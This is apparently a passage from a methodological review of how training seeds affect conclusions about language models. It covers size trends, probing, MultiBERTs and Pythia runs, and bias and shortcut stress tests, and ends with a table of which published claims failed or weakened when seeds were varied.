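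$$P(\text{wrong order}) \;=\; \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}\right)$$

Here Δ is the true gap, σ is the standard deviation across seeds, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. With one run per size, the result is Φ(−0.71), or 24%.

| True gap | 1 run per size | 5 runs per size | 10 runs per size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a standard deviation | 36% | 21% | 13% |
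| One standard deviation | 24% | 6% | 1% |
| Two standard deviations | 8% | 0.1% | Negligible |

If performance truly rises by 1 point at each step across five model sizes, each of the four steps still has a 24% chance of showing a drop, so the curve will show about one false dip on average. A lucky run at a middle size also makes the gain before it look larger and the gain after it look smaller, which can be mistaken for a plateau.

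Failed runs make this worse. Two of the ten Pythia runs at 410 million parameters failed, so a researcher who trained only one run at that size would have had about a one in five chance of getting a failed one. She might then have concluded that the recipe stops improving at 410 million parameters.

Using the same seed number at every size doesn't solve the problem, because networks of different sizes can't start from the same weights. Zhao and colleagues built curves across model sizes using one initialisation and shuffling seed per curve, on tasks where runs either succeed or fail. Some curves rose smoothly and others jumped abruptly, depending on the seed.

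Suppose the chance of success on a task is 20% for a small model, 50% for a medium one and 80% for a large one, and each size has one run. A curve of success against model size then jumps at the medium size 32% of the time and at the large size 32% of the time. It stays flat 16% of the time, and in the remaining 20% a smaller model succeeds where a larger one fails. The chance of success rises steadily with size in all these cases.

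### Fifty fine-tuned BERTs per size

Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned their BERTs instead of fitting probes. For each of three tasks, they fine-tuned each of the ten pretrained models of a given size five times, which gave 50 models per size per task. The tasks were MNLI, QQP and SST-2, which tests whether a sentence is positive or negative.

On MNLI, average accuracy hardly depended on the seed, while individual predictions depended on it a good deal:

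| Size | Accuracy | Standard deviation of accuracy | Predictions that differ, same pretraining seed | Predictions that differ, different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini | 74.3% | 0.2 | 7.2% | 10.7% |
| Small | 76.7% | 0.3 | 7.2% | 10.7% |
| Medium | 78.9% | 0.3 | 8.0% | 10.7% |
| Base | 81.2% | 0.2 | 8.5% | 10.6% |
| Large | 83.8% | 0.2 | 8.6% | 10.1% |

Neighbouring BERT sizes differ in MNLI accuracy by at least 2.2 points, more than seven standard deviations. A single pair of runs would almost never put them in the wrong order, so the claim that larger BERTs are more accurate on MNLI is safe.

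The claim that a larger BERT is better on every item is harder to test, because the pretraining seed also affects which items a model gets right. Two Base models from different seeds have almost the same accuracy but give different answers on 10.6% of items, so each can be right where the other is wrong on up to about 5% of items. In a comparison of one Base model with one Large model, Large is worse on 4.5% of items and better on 7%. The 4.5% could therefore arise even if size had no effect.

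### The mixed-group baseline

Zhong and colleagues average over runs to estimate how often models of each size get each item right. They then count the items where the larger size's average is lower than the smaller size's by at least a chosen margin. Some of these are false discoveries caused by noise, and they use the mixed-group baseline to estimate how many.

They put five small and five large models in group A, and the other five of each size in group B. The two groups have the same make-up, so any difference between them on an item is noise. Counting the items where A falls below B by the same margin gives the baseline. With *t* as the margin, written as a negative number, the true share of items on which the larger size is worse satisfies

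$$\text{true share} \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,\text{observed share}(t) - \text{baseline share}(t)\,\big]$$

A small example shows why this works. With two models of each size, an item is flagged only if both large models get it wrong and both small ones get it right. In the baseline, each group has one small and one large model, and an item is flagged if both models in group A get it wrong and both in group B get it right.

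| Chance that a large model is right | Chance that a small model is right | Flagged in the real comparison | Flagged in the baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 6.25% | 6.25% | 0 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.25% | 2.25% | −2% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

If the two sizes are equally good on an item, the false discoveries cancel on average. If the larger size is better, the baseline flags the item more often than the real comparison does, so subtracting the baseline removes too much. Only items on which the larger size is truly worse can add to the total, and each adds at most one item. On average, the difference therefore can't exceed the true share of items on which the larger size is worse.

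The proof requires independent models, and five fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model are not independent. Zhong and colleagues give a counterexample. Suppose one in ten pretraining runs of a small model always gets an item right after fine-tuning and the other nine always get it wrong, while every large model gets it right in 20% of its fine-tunings. The large size is better on average (20% against 10%). But with two pretraining runs per size, there is a 1% chance that both small runs always get the item right, which makes the large size look 80 points worse. The mixed groups can never differ by more than 50 points, so the baseline misses this false discovery.

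They solved this by combining the five fine-tuned copies of each pretrained model into one set of predictions, which left ten independent sets per size. With a margin of 40 points, Large was worse than Mini on 4.22% of MNLI items and the baseline rate was 0.35%, a difference of 3.87%. Treating all 50 models as independent would have given 6%. Large is about 10 points more accurate than Mini overall, but it does have real losses on some items. For Large against Base, the corrected lower bound is 1.2%, while the naive count is 4.5%.

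Two details weaken the 4% figure slightly. The 40-point margin was chosen because it gave the highest bound, and Zhong and colleagues estimate that this choice inflates the result by about a tenth. The inequality also holds on average over seeds, so a single estimate can exceed the true share, and the figure has no confidence level.

They also tried the classical approach of running Fisher's exact test on each item and applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the p-values. With ten pretrained models per size, this gave a lower bound of 1.9% for Large against Mini and zero for Large against Base, even though they chose the false discovery rate that favoured it most. With two models per size, it found nothing, because the smallest p-value Fisher's test can give is then 1/6. In the same setting, the mixed-group method gave lower bounds of 1.9% and 0.4%, respectively. It benefits from the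 many items that all models get right or all get wrong, since these produce no false discoveries.

Mislabelled items explain only part of the result. One of the researchers examined a mix of items without knowing which ones Mini almost always gets right and Large almost always gets wrong. On MNLI he judged 66% of those items to be correctly labelled, compared with 86% of the rest. Neither he nor a second annotator found a pattern in the correctly labelled items on which Large does worse than Mini.

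A researcher could apply the same method to probes by averaging several probe fits per run and comparing ten Pythia runs of two sizes. This would show whether some words' parts of speech are harder to decode from a larger model than from a smaller one, which average probe scores can't show.

### Ten runs at 7 billion parameters

The BERTs have at most 24 layers and a few hundred million parameters. Madaan and colleagues measured how much benchmark scores vary between seeds in a much larger model, using their ten Llama-2-7B runs. They computed the standard deviation across seeds and averaged it over all 21 checkpoints. The table shows eight of their 14 results. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the score difference that two runs of the same recipe would exceed one time in twenty.

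| Benchmark | Questions | Mean final score | Standard deviation across seeds | Standard error from the questions | Gap exceeded one time in twenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.6 |
| MMLU, completion format | 14,042 | 37.5 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.6 |
| TriviaQA | 11,313 | 42.7 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 1.2 |
| MMLU, standard format | 14,042 | 25.9 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 1.6 |
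| ARC (Challenge) | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.80 | 1.40 | 2.2 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | 29.1 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 2.4 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 11.9 | 1.11 | 2.03 | 3.1 |
| COPA | 100 | 78.8 | 2.15 | 4.23 | 6.0 |

Madaan and colleagues conclude that the variation between seeds is generally well below the 95% confidence interval from a single model. But they compare one standard deviation across seeds with an interval that extends 1.96 standard errors on each side. Dividing the interval's half-width by 1.96 gives the standard errors in the table, and the standard deviation across seeds is larger than the standard error on five of the 14 benchmark versions.

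They also recommend scores based on probabilities, such as the probability a model gives its answer, over plain accuracy, because the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation is much higher. On standard MMLU, the ratio rises from 52 to 348. That ratio can mislead, because the ten models were still near chance on MMLU, with a mean probability of 0.2511 against a chance level of 0.25, and their scores barely rose during training. Dividing the improvement across checkpoints or sizes by the variation between seeds would better show whether a measure can detect a size effect. The same applies to probes, where codelength is the smoother alternative to accuracy.

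The ten runs share one data order, so the figures may be lower than a full change of seed would give. The runs also cover only one model size, so they show how large a gap between sizes has to be to exceed the variation between seeds, but they don't measure the trend across sizes.

### Size claims from probes

Most multi-seed evidence on probes comes from *PolyPythias*, where scores rise with model size across ten seeds and attention heads tend to form slightly earlier in larger models. Most claims about larger models depend on single runs. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, for instance, the main Pythia runs with 410 million and 12 billion parameters distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words almost equally well. This suggests a plateau, but the study checked other seeds only at 14 million parameters.

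In a more recent example, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave Pythia models a list pairing names with one-word tasks, followed by distracting text and a question about one of the names. A linear probe on a middle layer had to predict the right task. Guessing among the six listed tasks would be right 17% of the time. The probes ended training near that level in the models with 160 and 410 million parameters, but reached 65% to 71% in those with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion.

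This looks like a threshold between 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The gap is about 50 points, large enough that size very probably matters. But the significance tests for the rise at each size compare checkpoints of one run, so they show only that this run improved. There are only five runs, and if size had no effect, the two smallest models would still be the two worst one time in ten. Ravulapalli and Chadha note that one of their confidence intervals doesn't account for variation between training seeds.

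The threshold's location is less certain than its existence. In Yang and Park's fine-tuning test, scores varied widely between seeds at 410 million parameters, so another seed at that size might also do better on the name-and-task probe. Anyone could check this by running the probe on the nine other public runs at each of the two smaller sizes.

Another of their results differs by model size. They compared two probes restricted to different small sets of directions in the middle layer. One fell behind the other during training at the four sizes from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but at 6.9 billion the estimate went the other way and was not significant. They had one run and seven checkpoints at that size, so the reversal could come from size, the seed or the small number of checkpoints.

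### Size claims from behaviour

Seeds continue to matter as models grow. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much models of the same size disagree. They averaged the log probabilities of the models in a group, rescaled them to form one combined prediction, and subtracted its loss from the average loss of the individual models. The result is zero if all models agree. In the four public families whose members differ only in seed, it fell as

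$$\text{disagreement} \;\propto\; N^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma \approx 0.14 \text{ to } 0.20$$

where *N* is the number of parameters. A model with ten times the parameters therefore has only 27% to 37% less disagreement between seeds, and halving the disagreement takes 32 to about 150 times as many. (Their captions give two values for Pythia, 0.138 and 0.200, which are the ends of this range.) The error that remains above the estimated minimum loss falls faster with size, so disagreement between seeds makes up a growing share of it. In Pythia, disagreement also shrinks more slowly on tokens that are hard to predict.

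These results are for next-token predictions, and benchmark scores can behave differently. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy across eight seeds of 1.3-billion-parameter models, each trained on 100 billion tokens. Much of the variation remained when the data order was fixed and only the initial weights changed. HellaSwag scores were relatively stable, as they were in Madaan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models.

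*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* reports that the effect of artificial bracket strings on BLiMP grammar scores changes sign between model sizes and data mixtures in single-run comparisons. At 3 billion parameters, the effect also changed sign across three seeds, and scores from ordinary pretraining alone varied by 1.6 points. Without the three seeds, a reader could have taken the sign changes between sizes for a real dependence on size.

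Few studies train several seeds at several large sizes. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026), which compares training methods, trains three seeds for nearly every configuration at 360 million, 1.3 billion and 3.1 billion parameters, and describes such replication as uncommon at this scale. In one configuration at 1.3 billion, one of the three seeds diverged. If that had been the only run, the method would have appeared to fail at that size.

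### Fitting a size trend

To fit a size trend, a researcher should reduce each run to one score, averaged over probe fits and test words, and then regress these scores on the logarithm of model size:

$$y_r \;=\; a + b\,x_r + \varepsilon_r, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(b) \;=\; \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sum_r (x_r - \bar{x})^2}}$$

Here *y_r* is the score of run *r*, *x_r* is the base-10 logarithm of its parameter count, and *b* is the gain in points for a tenfold increase in size. The sum is over training runs, so extra test words don't add terms.

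For the five PolyPythias sizes and a standard deviation of 1 point across seeds, the standard error of *b* is 0.87 points with one run per size and 0.27 with ten. With one run per size, 10,000 test words and 90% accuracy, a regression on individual words would give a standard error of about 0.26 points, less than a third of the correct 0.87.

One run per size is even weaker evidence because the researcher has to estimate the spread, σ, from how far five points lie from a line, which leaves three degrees of freedom. The 95% interval for *b* is then about ±2.8 points, too wide to reliably detect a true gain of 2 points per tenfold increase in size. With ten runs per size, the interval is ±0.55.

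A failed run distorts the estimated slope most when it is at either end of the size range. If the only run at 410 million parameters scored 10 points too low, the slope would fall by 5.7 points, enough to turn a true gain of 2 points into an apparent loss. With ten runs at that size, one such failure would lower the slope by 0.6 points. Reporting the fit with and without outlier runs, or fitting the median score at each size, shows how much they affect the slope.

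Several runs per size also let researchers test for a dip or a plateau. The spread within each size estimates the seed noise without assuming a linear trend. If the average scores deviate from a straight line by more than this noise can explain, the trend is not linear. With one run per size, researchers can't tell a bend from the effect of an unlucky seed.

The spread across seeds may also change with model size. In Zhong and colleagues' MNLI models, the share of squared error from the pretraining seed fell from 0.017 for Mini to 0.007 for Large, while the share from the fine-tuning seed rose from 0.036 to 0.043. A bootstrap that resamples whole runs separately for each size allows for such differences but needs more than a few runs per size.

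Researchers have to assume the seed variance of any model size that has only one run. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) combines ten Pythia runs at each size up to 410 million parameters with single runs at sizes from 1 to 12 billion. A researcher who fits a trend to these runs can assume that the larger models vary as much across seeds as the smaller ones. That would be cautious if larger models vary less, but it would miss failures that occur only at larger sizes.

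In *Your fairness may vary*, Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned more than a dozen released models, from 12 to 400 million parameters, to detect toxic text. Size explained little of the variation in fairness, measured by how much error rates differ between texts that mention a topic such as religion and texts that don't. Fairness could also vary more than accuracy between random initialisations. Each model came from one pretraining run, and the models differed in architecture and training method as well as size, so the result doesn't show how scaling up a single recipe affects fairness.

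Published multi-seed probing results appear to stop at models with 410 million parameters. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' data include two other public model families with independent seeds, DataDecide and Delphi, but they measured loss and disagreement rather than probe scores. It is unknown whether probe scores vary more or less between seeds in models with billions of parameters.

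## Which published conclusions failed or weakened when seeds were varied?

Conclusions about social bias have failed most clearly. Several standard bias tests produce different results, sometimes opposite ones, for BERT models that differ only in their pretraining seed, even though these models score almost identically on ordinary benchmarks. Results also vary a good deal on tests of whether a model relies on shortcuts. Most of these tests use a model's predictions or vectors directly, without fitting a probe, so they are only indirect evidence about probes for part of speech or grammar.

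### What counts as a failure

A conclusion about a pretraining recipe has failed if, with new seeds, an effect changes sign, two models swap order, the uncertainty interval includes zero effect, or a claimed location changes, for example from one layer to another. It has weakened if the effect remains but is smaller or less general than the researchers claimed. In all these cases, the conclusion can still be true of the original checkpoint.

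A single reversed run refutes the claim that every run shows an effect, but the average effect may still be real. If an effect averages one standard deviation above zero across seeds, each run has a 16% chance of showing the wrong sign, and at least one of five runs will do so 58% of the time. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that there is no effect either, because a handful of runs gives a wide interval whether or not the effect exists.

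Which seed changed also matters. Varying the pretraining seed tests whether a conclusion holds across models pretrained with the same recipe, while varying the fine-tuning or probe seed tests only the steps after pretraining. In one case, the seed only selected the attention heads for a control experiment, and the model stayed the same.

### Three bias tests on ten BERTs

In *How Reliable are Model Diagnostics?*, Aribandi, Tay and Metzler (2021) pretrained five copies each of BERT-Base and BERT-Large, varying the initial weights and the order of the training examples. They ran three bias tests on every copy.

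Two of the tests are CrowS-Pairs, which van der Wal and colleagues also used, and the similar StereoSet. Both score a model by the percentage of pairs in which it finds the stereotyped sentence more likely, so 50 is neutral. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five runs for some of the categories. The last column, calculated separately, gives the largest standard deviation that could arise if every run decided each pair independently by a coin toss, √(0.25/*N*) for *N* pairs.

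| Test and category | Pairs | BERT-Base | BERT-Large | Coin-toss limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, all | 1,508 | 57.1 ± 2.8 | 60.3 ± 1.7 | 1.3 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 516 | 54.4 ± 4.7 | 55.9 ± 2.7 | 2.2 |
| CrowS-Pairs, religion | 105 | 68.9 ± 8.0 | 72.2 ± 2.1 | 4.9 |
| StereoSet, all | 4,226 | 57.4 ± 0.7 | 59.0 ± 0.7 | 0.8 |
| StereoSet, race | 1,938 | 54.8 ± 1.1 | 56.4 ± 0.8 | 1.1 |
| StereoSet, religion | 156 | 51.8 ± 2.8 | 54.4 ± 3.3 | 4.0 |

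The overall conclusion holds, since BERT-Base and BERT-Large both show a mild preference for stereotypes on both tests. Conclusions about single categories are less reliable. For race on CrowS-Pairs, the 95% interval from the five BERT-Base runs is 48.6 to 60.2, which includes the neutral score of 50, while the BERT-Large interval is 52.5 to 59.3. A researcher with only one BERT-Base run could have found either no racial bias or a clear one.

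Van der Wal and colleagues suspected that the varying bias scores of the Pythia runs were mostly noise from the benchmarks. That explanation fits StereoSet here, where the spread across seeds is about what coin tosses could produce, but not the race category of CrowS-Pairs, where BERT-Base's scores vary twice as much as coin tosses would. Chance would produce a spread that large about one time in a thousand, or one in fifty after allowing for the other categories and the second model size. So a seed seems to shift many of these pairs in the same direction. The runs may differ in how strongly they associate race with other words in general, or in the probability of a few words that many pairs share.

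The two tests also give different results for religion, with the same BERT-Base runs looking strongly biased on CrowS-Pairs and almost neutral on StereoSet. The averages differ by 17 points, which no choice of seed explains, so here the conclusion depends on the test.

The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) compares vectors instead of probabilities. It takes two sets of target sentences, such as sentences about mental illness (*X*) and physical illness (*Y*), and two sets of attribute sentences, such as sentences about temporary (*A*) and permanent (*B*) things. For each target sentence, *s* is its average cosine similarity to *A* minus its average similarity to *B*. The effect size is

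$$d \;=\; \frac{\bar{s}_X - \bar{s}_Y}{\sigma_s}$$

The numerator is the difference between the two target sets' average *s*, and σ_s is the standard deviation of *s* over all the target sentences. If *s* averages 0.03 for mental illness and −0.01 for physical illness, and its standard deviation is 0.05, then *d* is 0.8. Small shifts in cosine similarity can therefore produce a large effect or reverse its sign.

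The effects often differed in sign across the five runs, and the same test was significant in some runs and not in others. The result for a single checkpoint could also change when Aribandi and colleagues switched from the vector for the whole sentence to the vectors of the words of interest.

The significance test in SEAT shuffles the target sentences between the two groups and leaves the model fixed. A p-value below 0.01 therefore supports a claim about one checkpoint, and two checkpoints can give significant results in opposite directions without either being wrong. Large angles between probes of different seeds can come from arbitrary coordinates alone, but these reversals can't. Rearranging or rotating a network's coordinates leaves every cosine within that network unchanged, so a SEAT effect can change sign only if the sentence vectors lie differently relative to one another.

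Aribandi and colleagues suggest that this happens because pretraining rewards a model for correct probabilities but does little to directly constrain how its sentence vectors are arranged. As a check, they grouped the vectors into two clusters and tested whether the clusters separated concepts such as pleasant and unpleasant sentences. The clusters often failed to do so, and how well they matched the concepts varied between runs and during training.

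Benchmark scores would not have revealed any of this, because the five BERT-Base models performed similarly after fine-tuning, scoring 91.2 ± 0.3% on sentiment (SST-2) and 92.1 ± 0.2% on a question-answering task (QNLI). Aribandi and colleagues advise researchers to apply a diagnostic result only to the checkpoint they tested. They examined only three tests and do not establish how reliable others are.

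### Gender correlations and leaderboards

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, attribute such results to underspecification, meaning that a training recipe can produce many models that do equally well on the main task but behave differently elsewhere, and the recipe does not determine which one results. They pretrained BERT-Large from five seeds and fine-tuned each model 20 times per task, giving 100 models per task.

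All the models were about equally good at rating how similar two sentences are, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. To look for gender shortcuts, D'Amour and colleagues compared how similar each model rated "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking". They repeated this for many occupations and correlated the gap between the two ratings with the share of women in each occupation. That correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models. On a task that involves working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy stayed between 0.960 and 0.965 while the gender correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

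These correlations are all positive, which still supports the claim that BERT-based systems pick up occupational stereotypes, but the strength of the effect varies from one model to another. Earlier work found correlations from 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of pronoun-resolving system, a range no wider than the one that seeds alone produce. A ranking of system types by this measure, with only one trained model of each, could easily reverse if the seeds changed.

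The published F statistics allow a rough split of the variance. With 20 fine-tunings per pretraining run, the share due to the pretraining seed is

$$\frac{F-1}{F-1+20}$$

For the gender correlations, *F* is 9.66 on the similarity task and 7.91 on pronouns, which means the pretraining seed accounts for 30% and 26% of the variation. In the pronoun experiment of Sellam and colleagues, it accounted for at least two thirds. They kept BERT frozen and trained a small network on top, whereas D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model, which probably adds variation. Both papers' estimates are imprecise, especially those of D'Amour and colleagues, which rest on five pretraining runs.

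D'Amour and colleagues also ran the five pretrained models on StereoSet without fine-tuning. Its main score, ICAT, is higher when a model prefers sensible sentences to nonsense and does not favour stereotypes. The five runs spanned 3.35 points, more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard in October 2020, which included three sizes of GPT-2, two of BERT and one other model. If the scores follow a bell curve, this range implies a standard deviation of about 1.4, and two runs of the same recipe would differ by more than 4 points one time in twenty. They retrained only BERT-Large, so how much the other five models' scores would vary is unknown, but the order of the six is still not good evidence about which design produces less bias.

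Some claims have been contradicted by evidence that did not come from varying pretraining seeds. Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that larger language models may show more pronounced bias. Baldini and colleagues weakened that claim with results from toxicity classifiers, and concluded that no general statement about size and fairness is possible. But each model had only one pretraining run, so we can't tell from the disagreement what a new run would change.

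### Stress tests for shortcuts

Models can do well on MNLI, the standard test of natural language inference, by relying on word overlap between the two sentences in each example. The HANS dataset targets this shortcut with pairs like "The judge near the lawyer left" and "The lawyer left", where the first contains every word of the second but doesn't imply it.

R. Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen reported in 2020 that BERT models differing only in their fine-tuning seed can have similar MNLI scores but generalise very differently. This refutes the claim that one fine-tuned model's score on a generalisation test describes the fine-tuning procedure. Every model started from the same pretrained BERT, so the study did not test the effect of the pretraining seed.

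D'Amour and colleagues varied both. Their 100 models all scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the main MNLI test, but they varied much more on HANS and on most of a set of tests that add spelling errors, negations or irrelevant phrases. By the same formula as above, the pretraining seed accounts for about 3% of the variance in MNLI accuracy, 17% on HANS and 55% on one of the spelling tests. (D'Amour and colleagues caution that their data probably don't meet the assumptions for an exact F-test.)

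The MNLI score also hardly predicted the HANS score. Their rank correlation was 0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.27, so choosing the model with the best MNLI score would not have found the one least reliant on word overlap. Performance on spelling errors was somewhat correlated with MNLI, at about 0.4.

Sellam and colleagues found the same pattern in their 25 BERT-Base runs. On HANS items where the word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer, accuracy varied by nearly 20 percentage points depending on the pretraining seed. They also counted how often two fine-tuned models gave the same answer:

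| Test items | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 93.6% | 90.1% |
| HANS, all items | 92.2% | 88.1% |
| HANS, items where the shortcut fails | 88.3% | 81.9% |

Changing the pretraining seed lowers agreement by 3.5 points on MNLI and 6.4 points on the hardest HANS items. The seed therefore has a larger effect on sentences unlike those in training. Yang and Park's small transformers also varied most on such sentences.

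D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress-test result describes one checkpoint and that claims about an architecture need several seeds. The evidence supports both conclusions. A score from one BERT is enough to show that a BERT can learn the shortcut, but not how strongly BERTs generally rely on it.

### The original BERT checkpoint

Google's original BERT-Base fell outside the range of the 25 MultiBERTs on QQP and SQuAD. Sellam and colleagues' models matched it on SQuAD after one million training steps, the same number used for the original, but did worse on the GLUE language-understanding tasks. After two million steps, they matched it on most GLUE tasks but did clearly better on SQuAD.

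The original could fall outside the range of 25 other runs by chance. If it were a 26th run of the same recipe, it would have the highest or lowest score on any given task about 8% of the time (2 in 26). Sellam and colleagues compared it on eight GLUE tasks and two versions of SQuAD. If the tasks were independent and the two versions of SQuAD counted as one, the original would fall outside the range on at least two of the nine about 15% of the time.

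That calculation ignores how far outside the range the original fell. It also treats the set-ups as identical, although the training text and sequence lengths differed. With only one original checkpoint, researchers can't separate the effect of the seed from that of the recipe. The conclusion that has failed is the narrower one that the scores of Google's checkpoint describe what researchers should expect when they rerun the published recipe as closely as they can.

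### A misleading control in Pythia 1B

Random seeds can also affect the experiments used to check a claim. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) looked for groups of attention heads that do a specific job in models with up to a billion active parameters. One job was induction, which here means predicting token B when token A reappears after the two random tokens have appeared together. In Pythia 1B, 11 heads gave the right token at least ten times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly. Turning them off cut accuracy from 4.05% to zero.

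Removing any 11 heads might have had the same effect, so Xu also turned off the same number of randomly chosen heads in each of the same layers. Accuracy rose to 36.05%. Taken at face value, this would mean the random heads had been suppressing an ability nine times greater than the model normally shows.

Xu then repeated the control with eight new random draws. Accuracy averaged 8.02% and ranged from 0.65% to 28.30%. A 95% interval for the average, which is rough because the results are skewed, runs from about 1% to 15% and includes the model's normal accuracy of 4.05%. Further tests on particular heads from the original draw revealed no mechanism for the jump. The claim of a ninefold release therefore fails, and the eight draws don't establish a smaller release.

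In the lowest draw of random heads, accuracy fell by 84%, almost as far as when the 11 induction heads were off. If Xu had drawn those heads first, random heads would have seemed nearly as important as the supposed circuit. In OLMo 1B and in the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE, the original control was close to the average of eight new draws.

Xu's main result uses a stricter group of three heads. Turning those off cut accuracy to 0.25%, compared with 4.40% for a single random control. Xu recommends several draws only when a control has a large or unexpected effect and considers one enough when its effect is small. This is risky because a single small effect can also be an unusual draw, which only more draws would show. Extra draws take little compute compared with pretraining, but they test only the control, not whether another run of the Pythia 1B recipe would have the same three heads.

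Xu varied the pretraining seed in a 51-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, some of which mentioned a secret code that the model had to repeat later. All six runs learned the task, but the heads that Xu's method picked out changed with the seed. In five runs they were in the last three of the eight layers, and in the other they were four heads in the first layer. Turning off those four heads cut accuracy from 0.84 to 0.15, while turning off four others in the same layer made no difference. These results still support the claim that a small group of heads does the task, but not the claim about where those heads are. In Pythia-14M, the head that attends to the adjective before an ambiguous noun also changed layers between seeds.

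In a second run, turning off the four heads with the same numbers as in the first run also cut accuracy, from 0.53 to 0.25, and Xu concludes that the two runs share these heads. That would be surprising, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, and two independent runs would pick the same four of 16 only about one time in 1,820. Xu's random control for the second run drew heads only from the last two layers, so it does not rule out that removing any four heads from the first layer would have cut accuracy as much.

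### Two well-known claims about BERT

In 2019, Ian Tenney, Dipanjan Das and Ellie Pavlick argued that BERT's layers follow the order of a classical language-processing pipeline: part of speech, sentence structure, names, the roles of the participants in an event, and finally coreference. The same year, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning reported that a linear map of BERT's vectors recovers syntax trees. Sellam and colleagues cite both papers when listing questions that the MultiBERTs could help answer, but they don't run the tests themselves.

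The five BERT seeds that Müller-Eberstein and colleagues probed support a coarse version of the pipeline claim, because average depths were stable and the syntactic tasks came before sentiment. But topic, which is not syntactic, came even earlier, and average depths don't show whether neighbouring tasks keep their order in every run. If two tasks had true depths of 5.5 and 5.9 layers, and each depth varied independently between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.3 layers, 17% of runs would put them in the wrong order. Counting the seeds in which each pair of tasks keeps its order would test the claim directly.

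Hewitt and Manning's probe looks for a matrix *B* for which

$$\lVert B\,(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2 \;\approx\; \text{number of steps between words } i \text{ and } j \text{ in the syntax tree}$$

In "the dog barked", "the" depends on "dog" and "dog" depends on "barked", so "the" and "barked" are two steps apart in the parse tree. If another seed produces the same vectors in rotated coordinates, a map *B* rotated to match fits them equally well. The claim that such a map exists can therefore hold in every run, although the map from one run would be useless in another. A retest would fit a new *B* to each of the 25 MultiBERTs and compare the tree scores, without new pretraining. The claim seems likely to pass, because probe scores for grammatical relations are stable across seeds.

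### The effect of unpublished checks

The published cases can't show how often conclusions fail, because researchers don't publish every check. They are more likely to publish one when a probing result collapses than when it holds in all 25 MultiBERTs. They also tend to check results that already look fragile, such as bias scores from a few hundred sentence pairs. Both habits make failures look more common than they are.

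Failures can also go unpublished. A researcher whose finding disappears on a second seed may drop the project, and a team that finds nothing in its one model may never write it up. Published findings are then more likely to come from lucky runs. Suppose many teams each train one model to look for an effect that averages 0.5 points, with a standard deviation of 1 point across seeds, and publish only if they measure at least 2 points. About 7% of them would publish, with an average effect of 2.4 points, nearly five times the true one. Repeating one of these published experiments with a new seed would give a result of the opposite sign 31% of the time, even though every team reported its measurement honestly.

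These biases work in opposite directions, and their sizes are unknown. A group could estimate the failure rate by listing published claims before running any tests, retesting each one on a multi-seed suite, and publishing every result. The estimate would still be rough. If six of 30 claims failed, it would be 20%, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 39%.

Individual papers can help by reporting both the checks that gave stable results and those that didn't. Aribandi and colleagues list every category of their two sentence-pair tests, and Xu reports the unremarkable controls for the OLMo models alongside the misleading one.

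### The verdicts

| Claim | Seed varied | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base prefers racial stereotypes on CrowS-Pairs (Aribandi and colleagues) | Pretraining | Interval from 48.6 to 60.2, where 50 is neutral | Failed for Base, held for Large |
| A SEAT effect in one BERT describes BERT in general (Aribandi and colleagues) | Pretraining | Effects often on both sides of zero | Failed on several tests |
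| StereoSet's leaderboard shows which designs are less biased (D'Amour and colleagues) | Pretraining | Five runs of one model span more than the top six models | Ranking unreliable |
| BERT-based systems pick up occupational stereotypes (D'Amour and colleagues) | Pretraining and fine-tuning | Correlations from 0.26 to 0.7, all positive | Sign held, strength varies |
| One model's HANS score describes BERT in general (Sellam and colleagues) | Pretraining and fine-tuning | Accuracy varies by nearly 20 points where the shortcut fails | Failed |
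| Fine-tuned BERTs with similar MNLI scores generalise alike (McCoy, Min and Linzen) | Fine-tuning | Large differences in generalisation | Failed |
| Google's BERT-Base scores describe its recipe (Sellam and colleagues) | Pretraining, with changes to the set-up | Outside all 25 runs on QQP and SQuAD | Failed as a guide to reruns, cause unresolved |
| Full retraining reduces occupational bias more than brief retraining (Sellam and colleagues) | Pretraining, with occupations resampled | p = 0.132 | Interval includes no effect |
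| BERT-Large is worse than BERT-Base on 4.5% of MNLI items (Zhong and colleagues) | Pretraining and fine-tuning | Lower bound of 1.2% after correction | Weakened |
| Heads in layer 3 of Pythia-14M resolve ambiguous words (*Start Making Sense(s)*) | Pretraining | Strongest head in layer 3 or layer 4 | Location moved |
| Four first-layer heads retrieve the secret code (Xu) | Pretraining | Method picks heads in the last three layers in five of six runs | Location moved |
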